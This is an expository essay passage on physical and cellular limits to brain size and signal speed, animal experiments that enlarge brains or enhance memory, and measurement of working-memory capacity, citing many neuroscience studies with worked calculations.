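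Myelin stops most of the leakage. The sheath has gaps about a millimetre apart, and the pulse jumps from one gap to the next. The time for each jump depends on the square of the ratio of gap spacing to axon width. In wider axons, the distance between gaps increases roughly in proportion to width, so each jump takes about the same time but carries the pulse further. Speed is therefore roughly proportional to width.

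*Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers* (Hartline and Colman, 2007) describes giant axons and myelin as the two basic ways animals evolved faster signals. Myelin saves a great deal of space. A squid's giant axon can be a millimetre wide and carries pulses at about 20 metres per second. A common rule of thumb for myelinated axons is 6 metres per second for each micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) of width, including the myelin sheath, so one just over 3 micrometres wide is as fast as the squid's.

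### Crossing between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum is the thick bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, measured its myelinated axons in two men who had died at 74 and 89. The average width inside the sheath was between 0.64 and 0.74 micrometres. With the sheath, such an axon is about 1 micrometre wide, so its speed should be about 6 metres per second. If the path from one side of the cortex to the other is 12 centimetres long, the crossing takes:

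0.12 metres ÷ 6 metres per second = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds

A signal would make the same crossing in about 3 milliseconds along the widest axon in these samples, which measured 5.1 micrometres inside the sheath. It would take more than 150 milliseconds along a bare axon 0.1 micrometres wide. *The brain timewise* gives a similar range for humans, from 3 to 300 milliseconds. The true average crossing time is probably longer than 20 milliseconds, because Liewald and colleagues could not identify the slower bare axons in their poorly preserved tissue.

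These delays are long enough to matter. Merkle (1989) points out in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* that people can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. That leaves time for at most five average crossings, even without counting delays at synapses.

### Wiring a larger brain

If a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape, every path becomes about 26 percent longer (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26). The 20-millisecond crossing then takes 25 milliseconds. A myelinated axon, already 26 percent longer, would also have to be 26 percent wider to bring the crossing back to 20 milliseconds, so it would take up twice the volume (1.26³ ≈ 2). If the larger brain also had twice as many of these axons, its white matter would quadruple. This would push the cortex further apart and lengthen the paths again.

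Bare axons would be even harder to speed up, because each would have to be 59 percent wider and would fill more than three times the volume. Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use, so these longer, wider axons would also need about twice as much energy.

Larger brains save space by thickening only a few axons. If one axon in 100 becomes five times as wide, the whole bundle takes up only 24 percent more space, whereas making every axon five times as wide would take 25 times the space. According to *The brain timewise*, the shortest crossing time is under 5 milliseconds in all mammals, because the thickest axons are thicker in larger brains. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* notes that recorded crossing times are also similar in rats, monkeys and humans. But Liewald and colleagues warn that electrical recordings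 tend to pick up the fastest axons. Most axons stay thin, so the average delay still grows with brain size.

White matter also takes up a growing share of the brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that it makes up 9 percent of the brain in pygmy marmosets, which are tiny monkeys, and about 35 percent in humans. Hofman predicts that it would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain. Researchers describe its growth with a power law:

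white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)^*b*

*Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* puts *b* at 1.18 for monkeys, apes and humans, while studies of wider groups of mammals have found values up to 1.33. So when grey matter doubles, white matter grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5. That is much less than the fourfold growth needed to double the number of long axons and keep their delays constant, so larger brains must have fewer long axons relative to their grey matter, longer delays, or both.

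Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, worked out what they give up. Karbowski assumed that a larger brain would ideally have more specialised areas, the same chance of a direct connection between any two areas, and no longer delays between them. Call the number of areas *K*, the chance of a direct connection *Q* and the delay *τ*. The argument has four steps:

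1. The volume of white matter is proportional to the number of axons × their length × their width².
2. Axons have to be longer to connect more areas, so length is proportional to *K*√*Q*.
3. In myelinated axons the delay is proportional to length ÷ width, so width is proportional to *K*√*Q* ÷ *τ*.
4. Combining these, and leaving out a small correction for the number of neurons, gives:

white matter ÷ grey matter ∝ *K*³ × *Q*^1.5 ÷ *τ*²

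The number of areas matters most because it affects both the length and width of axons. Across mammals, this number rises by about 32 percent when grey matter doubles. If *Q* and *τ* stayed constant, each doubling of grey matter would multiply white matter by 4.3.

By Karbowski's estimates, each doubling instead lengthens delays by about 15 percent and makes a direct connection between two areas about 18 percent less likely. With these figures, the formula gives 2.4-fold growth in white matter, which agrees with the measured range. The estimates are still rough because they rely on axon lengths for only four species, and Karbowski had to infer three of those lengths. With another plausible estimate of axon length, the chance of a connection would stay almost unchanged and delays would grow faster.

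If the same trends hold, a human brain with a third more grey matter would have about 8 percent fewer direct connections between areas and delays about 6 percent longer, which adds roughly a millisecond to the average crossing. Karbowski also calculates that a signal needs only about two steps to get from one area to another, whatever the size of the brain. Nobody has measured how much an extra millisecond would lower IQ, but changes this small do not look like a barrier.

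### The thinnest possible axon

Smaller neurons would shorten the paths that signals travel and leave room for more cells. The fine branches of axons in the cortex are about 0.3 micrometres wide on average, and the thinnest known axons are about 0.1. Thinner axons carry pulses more slowly and are more easily disrupted by the random opening of ion channels.

In *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated bare axons with 60 sodium channels per square micrometre of membrane. At that density, an axon 1 micrometre wide has about 190 sodium channels per micrometre of length, but one 0.1 micrometres wide has only 19. The core of a thin axon also has a high resistance, so charge that enters through one channel can't easily spread out. In axons narrower than 0.1 micrometres, single channels set off false pulses more than five times a second. Halving or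 doubling the density of channels did not change this result.

In a fuller analysis in 2005, Faisal, White and Laughlin found that false pulses become exponentially more common as an axon gets thinner. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* notes that they disrupt communication in axons thinner than 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (Karbowski, 2009) estimates that human neurons average only 1.7 pulses a second, so six false pulses a second would outnumber the real ones in a typical neuron.

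Even above this limit, noise makes the timing of pulses less regular, which reduces the information they carry. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated an axon 0.2 micrometres wide. Each pulse carried about 3.5 bits of information at the start (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question) but only 2.6 bits after 2 millimetres, although fewer than 1 percent of pulses failed to arrive. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

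The cell body also has a minimum size. Faisal and Laughlin put it at about 3 micrometres across, and *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* adds that very small cells would lack room for the mitochondria that supply their energy. In axons, however, noise limits thinness before lack of space does. Without noise, the parts of an axon could fit into a width of about 0.06 micrometres.

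Different channels might lower the limit. Laughlin told Scientific American that a channel with a stiffer "spring" would open by accident less often, but the neuron would have to spend more energy to open it. People with plenty of food could perhaps meet that energy demand, which our ancestors could not. This is speculative, and altering a protein that neurons throughout the brain depend on could easily do harm.

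Grey matter might not be much faster even if its channels were quieter. Thinner axons bring neurons closer together but carry pulses more slowly. Karbowski describes a calculation in which delays are shortest when wiring fills three-fifths of the grey matter. The share measured in real brains is close to that, so making the same kind of wiring thicker or thinner may gain little speed.

### Why most neurons have to be quiet

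After each pulse, the neuron has to pump the sodium back out. The pump uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, to push out three sodium atoms and bring in two potassium atoms. By Karbowski's calculation, about 1.5 billion sodium atoms enter a mouse neuron during one pulse, so pumping them out takes about 500 million molecules of ATP.

Karbowski estimated from the brain's glucose use that human neurons fire an average of 1.7 pulses a second. In this model, the grey matter uses about 5.5 watts, of which 80 percent goes to pulses, 15 percent to background activity at synapses, and 5 percent to leakage at rest. If the average rate rose to 10 pulses a second, the grey matter alone would need about 31 watts, which is more than the whole brain uses now.

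A low average rate means that only a few neurons can be very active at any moment:

largest active share = average rate ÷ rate of an active neuron

If an active neuron fires 50 times a second, about 3 percent of neurons (1.7 ÷ 50) can be active at once. Hofman cites a more generous limit of about 7 pulses a second, averaged over all axons, which would allow 14 percent. The brain can use different neurons for different tasks, but it can't run them all at once, so a drug couldn't add capacity simply by switching on the neurons that are quiet at a given moment.

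Merkle estimated an upper limit on the brain's total signalling from the energy each pulse uses. Sending a pulse one millimetre along a small myelinated axon takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. With 10 watts for signalling, all the pulses in a brain could together travel at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres, or 2 billion kilometres, each second. The real total must be lower, because unmyelinated and thicker axons use more energy and synapses also use some. More power would raise this limit in proportion, as long as the blood could deliver the fuel and carry away the heat.

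### Does heat limit the brain?

A larger brain produces more heat and has less surface for its volume, so it might seem likely to overheat. But blood flows through the whole brain and cools it from the inside. Karbowski found that deep in a large brain the temperature above that of the incoming blood is approximately:

temperature rise = power ÷ (brain volume × blood flow × heat capacity of blood)

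For a human brain, the power is 5.5 watts and the volume is 1,350 cubic centimetres. Each cubic centimetre of brain receives about 0.009 cubic centimetres of blood per second, and each cubic centimetre of blood absorbs about 4 joules per degree of warming, so the blood warms by about 0.1°C. If the brain doubles in size, the power and the volume both double, and the blood warms by the same amount if each part of the brain still receives as much blood.

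Heat doesn't seem to restrict firing rates much either. Brain damage begins at about 42°C, roughly five degrees above normal. In Karbowski's model, the temperature rises by at most 0.5 to 0.6°C, however fast the neurons fire, because the sodium pumps have a maximum speed. The safety margin is smaller in a fever, in a very hot place or when blood flow is poor. Sodium buildup becomes a problem before heat does. When axons of typical width fire about 50 times a second for long periods, the sodium concentration inside sometimes rises to the level outside, and the neuron loses the difference it needs to make a pulse.

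If the brain kept growing, blood vessels would eventually take up too much space, but no realistic enlargement would come near this limit. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick calculated in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995) that vessels fill about a fourteenth of the brain, and that this share doubles each time the brain doubles in width. After three doublings, vessels would fill about half the brain, and the rest would hold roughly 250 times as much brain tissue as a person has now.

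### Estimates of an overall ceiling

Cochrane and colleagues then asked what size of brain would process information fastest. They defined intelligence as the number of memories that a brain can compare with a new signal in a given time. A signal has to be able to reach every synapse, and the number of steps this takes depends on how many connections each element has:

steps = log(number of synapses) ÷ log(connections per element)

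More connections mean fewer steps, but they also take up space and make the brain wider. Cochrane and colleagues assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, 2 milliseconds per synapse and axons that carry pulses at 10 metres per second. They compared three designs:

| Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Width of brain | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
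| 10¹⁵ (everything connected) | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The human design does best because it divides the time about equally between synapses and axons. When Cochrane and colleagues varied axon speed and the number of connections, the best brain had about twice the present volume. The human brain performed 20 to 30 percent below it, so reaching the best design would improve performance by 25 to 43 percent.

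Several of their inputs are wrong. They assumed that the brain uses 50 watts instead of about 20, and that white matter fills 90 percent of it instead of about 35 percent. They also repeated the myth that people use less than 10 percent of their mental capacity. They argued that errors in the inputs matter little because performance hardly changes near the best design, which is a fair point about the brain's size. Their definition of intelligence is a more serious weakness. It leaves out how well a brain chooses what to compare, so we don't know how many IQ points a 25 percent gain on their measure would represent.

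Hofman reached a higher limit by extending the growth trends of primate brains, and concludes that processing power peaks at a brain size of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, or 2.6 times the present human size. As brains get bigger, white matter grows so fast that the cortex and its wiring take up more and more of the brain. The space left for everything else, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem, grows until the brain reaches about that size and then shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, no space would be left.

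This calculation is about volume, and Hofman assumes without showing that processing power peaks at the same point. The calculation also extends the trends far beyond any living primate and assumes the brain's layout stays the same. Hofman acknowledges that new structures or more specialised areas could change the result. In an earlier model that Hofman describes, the turning point was 2,800 cubic centimetres, because beyond that size the folds of the cortex would leave less room for axons to pass in and out.

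Laughlin told Scientific American that brains are more likely to face diminishing returns on further investment than a hard limit like the speed of light. This fits the evidence better than either ceiling does. Delays, wiring and the sparseness of connections all increase gradually with brain size, and none of the calculations includes a size at which a slightly larger brain would suddenly stop working. An average brain enlarged by a third would measure about 1,800 cubic centimetres, well below the best size in either model.

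### Which limits come from physics and which from cells

Any brain, whatever its material, needs time to send signals, space for its connections, energy, and a way to get rid of heat. But neurons are far from the physical limit on speed, since a pulse travelling at 6 metres per second is about 50 million times slower than light.

The tighter limits apply only to brains made from existing cells. Ion channels set the minimum width of an axon, sodium pumps limit how long a neuron can keep firing rapidly, and most synapses transmit signals chemically, which adds a millisecond or two. Hofman's ceiling also depends on how primate brains are laid out, so a different arrangement of the same cells might avoid it.

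Cochrane and colleagues argue that genetic engineering could not make the brain process information ten times as fast, because it would have to improve axons, synapses, pulse length and heat removal all at once. Heat looks less serious than they thought, but the other requirements are a good reason to doubt a tenfold gain in speed from ordinary neurons. They are a much weaker objection to smaller gains. People whose neurons obey the same limits already differ by far more than 15 IQ points, so most people's intelligence must depend on something other than how fast or small a neuron can be.

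## What happens when animals' brains are enlarged or their learning is boosted?

If intelligence depends mostly on something other than how fast or small neurons can be, biologists can look for it by changing an animal's brain and testing whether the animal learns better. Some have made synapses strengthen more easily, which should let an animal learn faster with the neurons it already has. Others have added neurons, either using human DNA or by breeding the animals with the largest brains.

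### Mice that remember for longer

A brain stores much of what it learns by strengthening the synapses between neurons that are active at about the same time. The NMDA receptor, a channel on the receiving side of many synapses, detects this coincidence. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains that the channel opens only when the sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to the receptor, while the receiving neuron is active enough to push out the magnesium blocking the channel. Calcium then flows in and starts the reactions that strengthen the synapse.

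The two events don't have to happen exactly together, because the receptor keeps responding briefly after glutamate arrives. How long it responds depends on its parts, called subunits. Young animals have many NR2B subunits, which keep the channel open longer. Adults have fewer, so their synapses have a shorter window in which to strengthen. Joe Tsien, who led the best-known experiment, told Leff (1999) that the team wanted to see whether extra NR2B would restore this property in adults.

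*Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) describes a 1999 experiment in which Tang, Tsien and colleagues added extra copies of the NR2B gene to mouse embryos. At 10 days old, the altered mice had the same current through their receptors as ordinary mice. By 18 days, the current had fallen in ordinary mice but was still high in the altered ones.

The altered mice did better on every memory test. Mice sniff an unfamiliar object more than one they remember, and by this measure the altered mice still recognised an object after three days, when ordinary mice had forgotten it. They also froze more in a cage where they had received an electric shock, even ten days later. In a pool of cloudy water they found a hidden platform sooner in the third and fourth sessions, but ordinary mice then caught up.

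When the researchers kept returning the mice to the cage without shocks, the altered mice also stopped freezing sooner. This suggests that they learned faster both that the cage was dangerous and that it had become safe, rather than simply being more fearful.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009) produced a similar gain in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*). Cui, Jin and colleagues (2011) found that mice with extra NR2B also had better working memory (*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*).

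The extra NR2B also made some pain worse. *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2001) found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to injury and inflammation. For example, they licked themselves more after an injection of formalin, an irritant. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports the same result in a second line of altered mice, so the effect was probably not caused by where the added gene landed. The extra subunits were in two areas of the cortex that process pain but not in the spinal cord. Stronger synapses in those areas may prolong pain much as they prolong a memory.

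Several other single-gene changes improve memory in mice, according to *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription*. One increases the amount of the enzyme CaMKIV, another increases the enzyme adenylyl cyclase 1, and a third blocks the enzyme calcineurin. Extra CaMKIV, adenylyl cyclase 1 and NR2B all activate CREB, a protein that helps switch on the genes needed for lasting memories. Because these changes work partly through the same mechanism, combining them might add little.

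In 2013 a team led by Steven Goldman and Maiken Nedergaard injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the cells that support neurons. The human glia spread through the mice's brains, and these mice learned faster than mice given mouse glia. The team used mice with weakened immune systems because a normal immune system would have rejected the human cells.

### Why are laboratory mice so easy to improve?

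Algernon's law predicts that simple improvements to intelligence should be rare or have drawbacks, yet researchers keep finding them in mice. One reason may be that most laboratory mice live in bare cages with little to explore, which keeps their performance low. A gene that improves their memory may partly make up for this.

Tang and colleagues tested this in 2001 by giving half of their ordinary and altered mice three hours a day in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel, and changing the contents every two days. After two weeks, the amount of NR2B in the ordinary mice that spent time in the box had risen by 250 percent, and they did as well as the altered mice on the fear tests. Time in the box did not improve the altered mice's results on these tests.

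In tests of object memory, by contrast, both ordinary and altered mice benefited from the interesting box. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* reports that ordinary mice from the box did as well as altered mice without it, and that altered mice from the box remembered an object for up to a week. So the gene did more than make up for a dull cage, but on some tests the box alone helped as much as the gene. People who grow up with schools, books and conversation may already have had much of the benefit that the box gave the mice.

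Some harms can also go unnoticed in the laboratory, where mice have food and no predators. A mouse can survive there with longer-lasting pain or a brain that uses more energy, but either could kill it in the wild. The fall in NR2B as mice grow up may also be useful, for example by protecting old memories from new ones, and a test lasting a few days would not show this.

Researchers are also more likely to publish when a change improves memory than when it does nothing, which makes successes look more common than they are. Most of the tests measure how long a mouse remembers one event or place, which is a much narrower ability than general intelligence (g).

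### How human genes add neurons to the cortex

Adding neurons is a more ambitious change, because it has to happen while the brain is forming. Cortical neurons come from stem cells called radial glia. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that when one of these cells divides, it usually produces another radial glial cell and a basal progenitor, which can divide again before its descendants become neurons.

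Each extra round of division by basal progenitors can double the number of neurons they produce. A progenitor that divides straight into neurons produces two. If it first divides into two progenitors, which then divide into neurons, it produces four, and another such round makes eight. A small change in how these cells divide can therefore have a large effect on the size of the cortex. Most of the extra neurons end up in the upper layers, because the brain makes those layers last.

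*ARHGAP11B* is the best-studied human gene that increases this copying. It arose when part of another gene was duplicated about five million years ago, after our ancestors had separated from those of chimpanzees. A later change to a single DNA letter gave its protein a new ending, without which the gene does not multiply basal progenitors.

Researchers have added the human-specific gene ARHGAP11B to the developing brains of several animals. Florio and colleagues (2015) found in *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* that it increased the number of basal progenitors in mouse embryos. A mouse's cortex is normally smooth, but the added gene made it fold in half of the cases, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.

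Ferret cortex is a closer match to human cortex, because it is already folded and has many of the progenitors that multiply in ours. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that ferrets given this human gene had three times as many dividing cells in the layer where basal progenitors live. They also made neurons for longer. Of the cells marked as dividing five days after birth, about 20 percent in the altered tissue became neurons of a type common in the upper layers, compared with none in ordinary ferrets. Each of these measurements came from only three or four experiments, but the differences were large.

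In mice and ferrets, the researchers had made the gene ARHGAP11B much more active than normal. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, therefore gave marmosets the gene together with the human DNA that controls its activity. The gene was about as active in the marmoset fetuses as in a human fetus, and the fetuses developed a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons and some folds.

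The team did not let any of these marmosets be born. Heide and Huttner (2020), in *Genetically modified non-human primate fetuses as models*, explain that extra neurons can also cause disease, including seizures, and that the team could not predict how the animals would behave or whether the animals would suffer. So the experiment shows that the gene enlarges a monkey's cortex, but not what the larger cortex can do.

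The only evidence on behaviour comes from mice. *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion* (Xing and colleagues, 2021) describes mice bred to have this human gene at a normal level of activity. The mice kept a larger cortex and extra upper-layer neurons into adulthood. They were also less anxious and adjusted better when something they had learned no longer applied. The extra neurons may have helped them adjust, but calmer mice can also do better on a test because they explore more.

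*Unraveling Neurodevelopment* describes a similar result with another human gene, *SERPINA3*. Mice that carried it had more upper-layer neurons, some folds in the cortex, and better learning and memory as adults.

### A smaller effect in a better experiment

Human DNA also differs from chimpanzee DNA in stretches that contain no genes but control how active nearby genes are. One of these, HARE5, increases the activity of a gene called *FZD8* in the cells that produce cortical neurons. Duke University's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015) reports that mouse embryos carrying the human version of HARE5 grew brains 12 percent larger than those of embryos carrying the chimpanzee version.

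That experiment had an important weakness. The team added HARE5 together with an extra copy of the mouse's own *Fzd8* gene. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* points out that they did not control for where in the genome the new DNA landed, which can also affect how active a gene is.

Ten years later, the same laboratory replaced the mouse version of HARE5 with the human one at its normal location in the genome. *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (Liu, Silver and colleagues, 2025) again reported a larger cortex, but the increase was much smaller. One of the journal's referees put the increase in the first draft at about 6 percent, and another at only 2 or 3 percent.

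The increase in neurons was also less certain than it first looked. The draft reported between 12.5 and 21.9 percent more neurons, and the larger figure came from newborn mice. When the team recounted the neurons in a given area of cortex, the difference in newborns was no longer statistically significant, so they dropped that result. Three-week-old mice still had significantly more neurons.

Different regions of the altered cortex also worked more independently. A referee suggested that this might reflect lost connections. Liu and colleagues then counted the synapses and found no significant change, but they acknowledged that with more neurons, each neuron could have fewer synapses. That would fit the pattern across mammals, in which neurons in larger brains are less well connected. Liu and colleagues did not report that the mice learned better.

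Duke University's *What Makes Us Human* notes that some variants within HARE5 are associated with autism. This link doesn't show that the human version itself causes autism, but it suggests that changing this DNA further could be risky.

HARE5 is one of very few such cases. Song, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* that biologists have firmly linked only a handful of human-specific changes outside genes to any effect on the body or brain. More candidates are appearing. *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis* (Mosti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects one of them, HAR1984, to the growth of the cortex. Mice without another, HAR123, adapt less well when a task changes, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*. But removing a piece of DNA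 can only show that a brain needs it, not that a stronger version would improve a healthy brain.

### Monkeys with a human gene

The monkeys with the best evidence of improved memory did not have larger brains. *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes 11 rhesus monkeys engineered to carry the human version of *MCPH1*, a gene that causes abnormally small brains when damaged. Their brains matured more slowly than usual. They did better than ordinary monkeys, and reacted faster, in a test where they had to remember a picture briefly and then pick it out.

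In *A transgenic monkey model for the study of human brain evolution*, Shi and Su (2019) compare this slow development to neoteny, the human tendency to keep juvenile features for longer. Developing slowly may give a young brain more time to learn from experience. But only a handful of the monkeys took the memory test, so a few unusually able animals could have produced the result.

Members of the same group later gave monkeys *SRGAP2C*, a human gene that affects how neurons grow their branches. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports changes in the brain's development and connections. Such changes could affect intelligence even if they add no neurons.

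### Did one letter separate us from Neanderthals?

A gene can have a large effect in animals but make little difference among people. In 2022, Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern human version of *TKTL1* produces more basal progenitors in mice and ferrets than the Neanderthal version does. The two proteins differ by one amino acid. The researchers proposed that this difference helped modern humans make more neurons, especially in the frontal lobe, the part of the brain most associated with planning.

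Some living people have the Neanderthal version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* identified 62 of them in UK Biobank and found little effect on their frontal lobes or overall performance on cognitive tests. The modern version therefore probably isn't essential for a normal human brain.

A modest effect is still possible. The gene is on the X chromosome, and 45 of the 62 were women who also had a modern copy. Only 17 people had no modern version at all. Even if all 17 had taken a full IQ test, chance would give their average a standard error of:

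15 ÷ √17 ≈ 3.6 IQ points

An effect of a few points could easily go unnoticed in so small a group.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding tests a different kind of change, because it works with variants already in a population. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brains that were large or small relative to their bodies. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains.

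Brain size changed quickly. After two generations, females in the large-brained lines had brains 9 percent bigger than those of females in the small-brained lines, according to *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4 percent, and the large-brained fish had 11.9 percent more neurons.

Large-brained females were better at learning which number of symbols led to food. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed a general advantage in learning, but Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their own conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) report a later experiment in which large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female.

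But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no such link when 96 female guppies had to keep relearning which choice brought a reward. The test could have missed a modest effect. In people, a 15.4 percent difference in brain volume corresponds to about 7 IQ points, or just under half a standard deviation. If guppies showed an effect that large and half of the 96 fish came from each type of line, the test would miss it more than a third of the time.

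Besides having smaller guts, the large-brained guppies had fewer young. But *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators, while brain size made no clear difference to males' survival. So even within one species, whether a larger brain benefits an animal overall can depend on its sex and surroundings.

### What carries over to people?

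Humans already have *ARHGAP11B* and the human versions of HARE5 and *MCPH1*. Song and colleagues report that every human genome examined so far contains the roughly ten duplicated human genes that appear to be functional. Giving these genes to a monkey repeats a step our ancestors already took, so it reveals little about what would happen if we went further. The spread of these genes to all humans fits Algernon's law.

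Song and colleagues warn that the human version of a gene may also work only alongside other human genes. Its effect could therefore be weaker in a mouse than in a person, or absent. An extra copy of *ARHGAP11B* might add neurons to a human cortex, but it could also cause the overgrowth and seizures that worried the marmoset researchers.

NR2B is different because people have the same receptor and its amount could in principle be raised. But the comparison with the toy-filled box suggests that someone who already has a stimulating life would gain less than a caged mouse. Greater sensitivity to lasting pain would also be a serious drawback. A mutation could easily have kept NR2B high in adults, so its decline probably has some advantage.

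The guppies are the closest model for enlarging human brains, although fish are only distant relatives. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* notes that researchers know of only a few human-specific genes with large effects on the cortex, and that many other changes probably had small effects. Selection can combine small effects without a new gene, as it has in livestock. In five generations, it produced a difference in brain size between the guppy lines equivalent to about two SDs of human brain volume. The drawbacks for the guppies would also matter less to people, who can eat more and often want small families. But the mixed results on learning suggest that the benefit of a brain that much larger is modest, as it appears to be in humans.

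## How much can the mind hold at once, and can training raise it?

Multiplying 47 by 36 without paper is hard mainly because a person has to remember the result of each step while working on the next. Working memory stores these results, and it can hold only a little at a time. Its capacity is easy to measure, and people with a larger capacity tend to reason better. If practice could increase it, people might become more intelligent without changes to their genes or brain size.

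### From seven items to four

The best-known estimate comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. The limit depends much more on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, than on how much information each one contains. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. If the limit were a fixed amount of information, as Miller had expected, people would remember 23 binary digits (zeros and ones), which carry one bit each, but only two or three words drawn from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each. They actually remembered about nine binary digits and about five words.

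People can hold more information by making each chunk larger. Hardly anyone can repeat 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. But someone who has learned to replace each group of three binary digits with a digit from 0 to 7 only has to remember 5 0 4 7 1 6. The psychologist Sidney Smith taught codes like this to 20 people in 5 or 10 minutes, and every code increased the number of binary digits they could repeat.

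Miller suspected it was a coincidence that the number seven kept appearing in different experiments. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is lower, because people group items without being told to. For example, someone who hears the letters FBICBSIBMIRS may notice four abbreviations and remember the twelve letters as four chunks. To count chunks properly, experimenters have to prevent this grouping. They can briefly show many items at once, or make people repeat a word aloud so that they can't silently rehearse the list. People then remember three to five items, about four on average. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes an earlier theory that predicted both numbers, seven with help from long-term memory and four without it.

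### Counting coloured squares

The change-detection task is a common way to measure this capacity. *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance* uses a version in which three, six or eight coloured squares appear for a quarter of a second. After a one-second gap, one square returns in either its old colour or a new one, and the person says whether the colour changed.

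A simple formula corrects for guessing. Suppose a person remembers *K* of the *N* squares. The chance that the returning square is one of them is *K* ÷ *N*, and in that case the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "changed" with some probability *g*. The hit rate *h* is the share of real changes that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of unchanged squares that the person wrongly calls changed:

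*h* = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*) × *g*

*f* = (1 − *K*/*N*) × *g*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the guesses:

*K* = *N* × (*h* − *f*)

If someone sees six squares, reports 75 percent of the changes and gives false alarms 25 percent of the time, *K* is 6 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 3.

Scores in that experiment ranged from 1.78 to 4.89, with a median of 3.16. Each score is an average over the three display sizes. Nobody can score above 3 on a display of three squares, so averaging lowers the best scores. The person who scored 4.89 must have averaged at least 5.8 on the larger displays.

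### Slots or a shared resource?

The formula assumes that working memory has a fixed number of slots, so a person either remembers a square or loses it completely. The rival view is that people spread a limited resource over everything they are trying to remember, so each extra item makes all the memories less precise.

Researchers can compare these views by measuring how precisely people remember. In 2008 Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck showed people coloured squares, then asked them to pick the colour of one from a colour wheel. Their answers became less precise as the number of squares rose to about three. Beyond that, precision stayed the same and people guessed more often, as they would if they had run out of slots. In the same year Paul Bays and Masud Husain tested memory for the position and angle of objects. They found that precision fell from one object to two and kept falling as the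 number increased, with no sign of a fixed number of slots.

The type of material also matters. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people remember about eight digits, six words, and four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. People can rehearse digits and words silently, which explains part of the difference. But colours and cubes are both visual, and a fixed number of memory slots would explain the gap between them only if a cube takes up more than one slot.

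*K* can also underestimate what people remember. In some experiments, a cue appears after the squares vanish and shows which one will be tested. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* notes that *K* then rises with the number of squares, so people must briefly have kept some information about more than four. "About four" therefore fairly describes how many simple things people can reliably use a second later, not how many compartments the brain has.

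### Why is the limit so low?

Calling the limit a capacity does not explain it, as Taatgen objected in *Dispelling the magic*, a reply to Cowan. Cowan proposes that the limit arises because attention can focus on only about four chunks at once. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many current theories similarly treat working memory as the part of long-term memory that attention keeps active.

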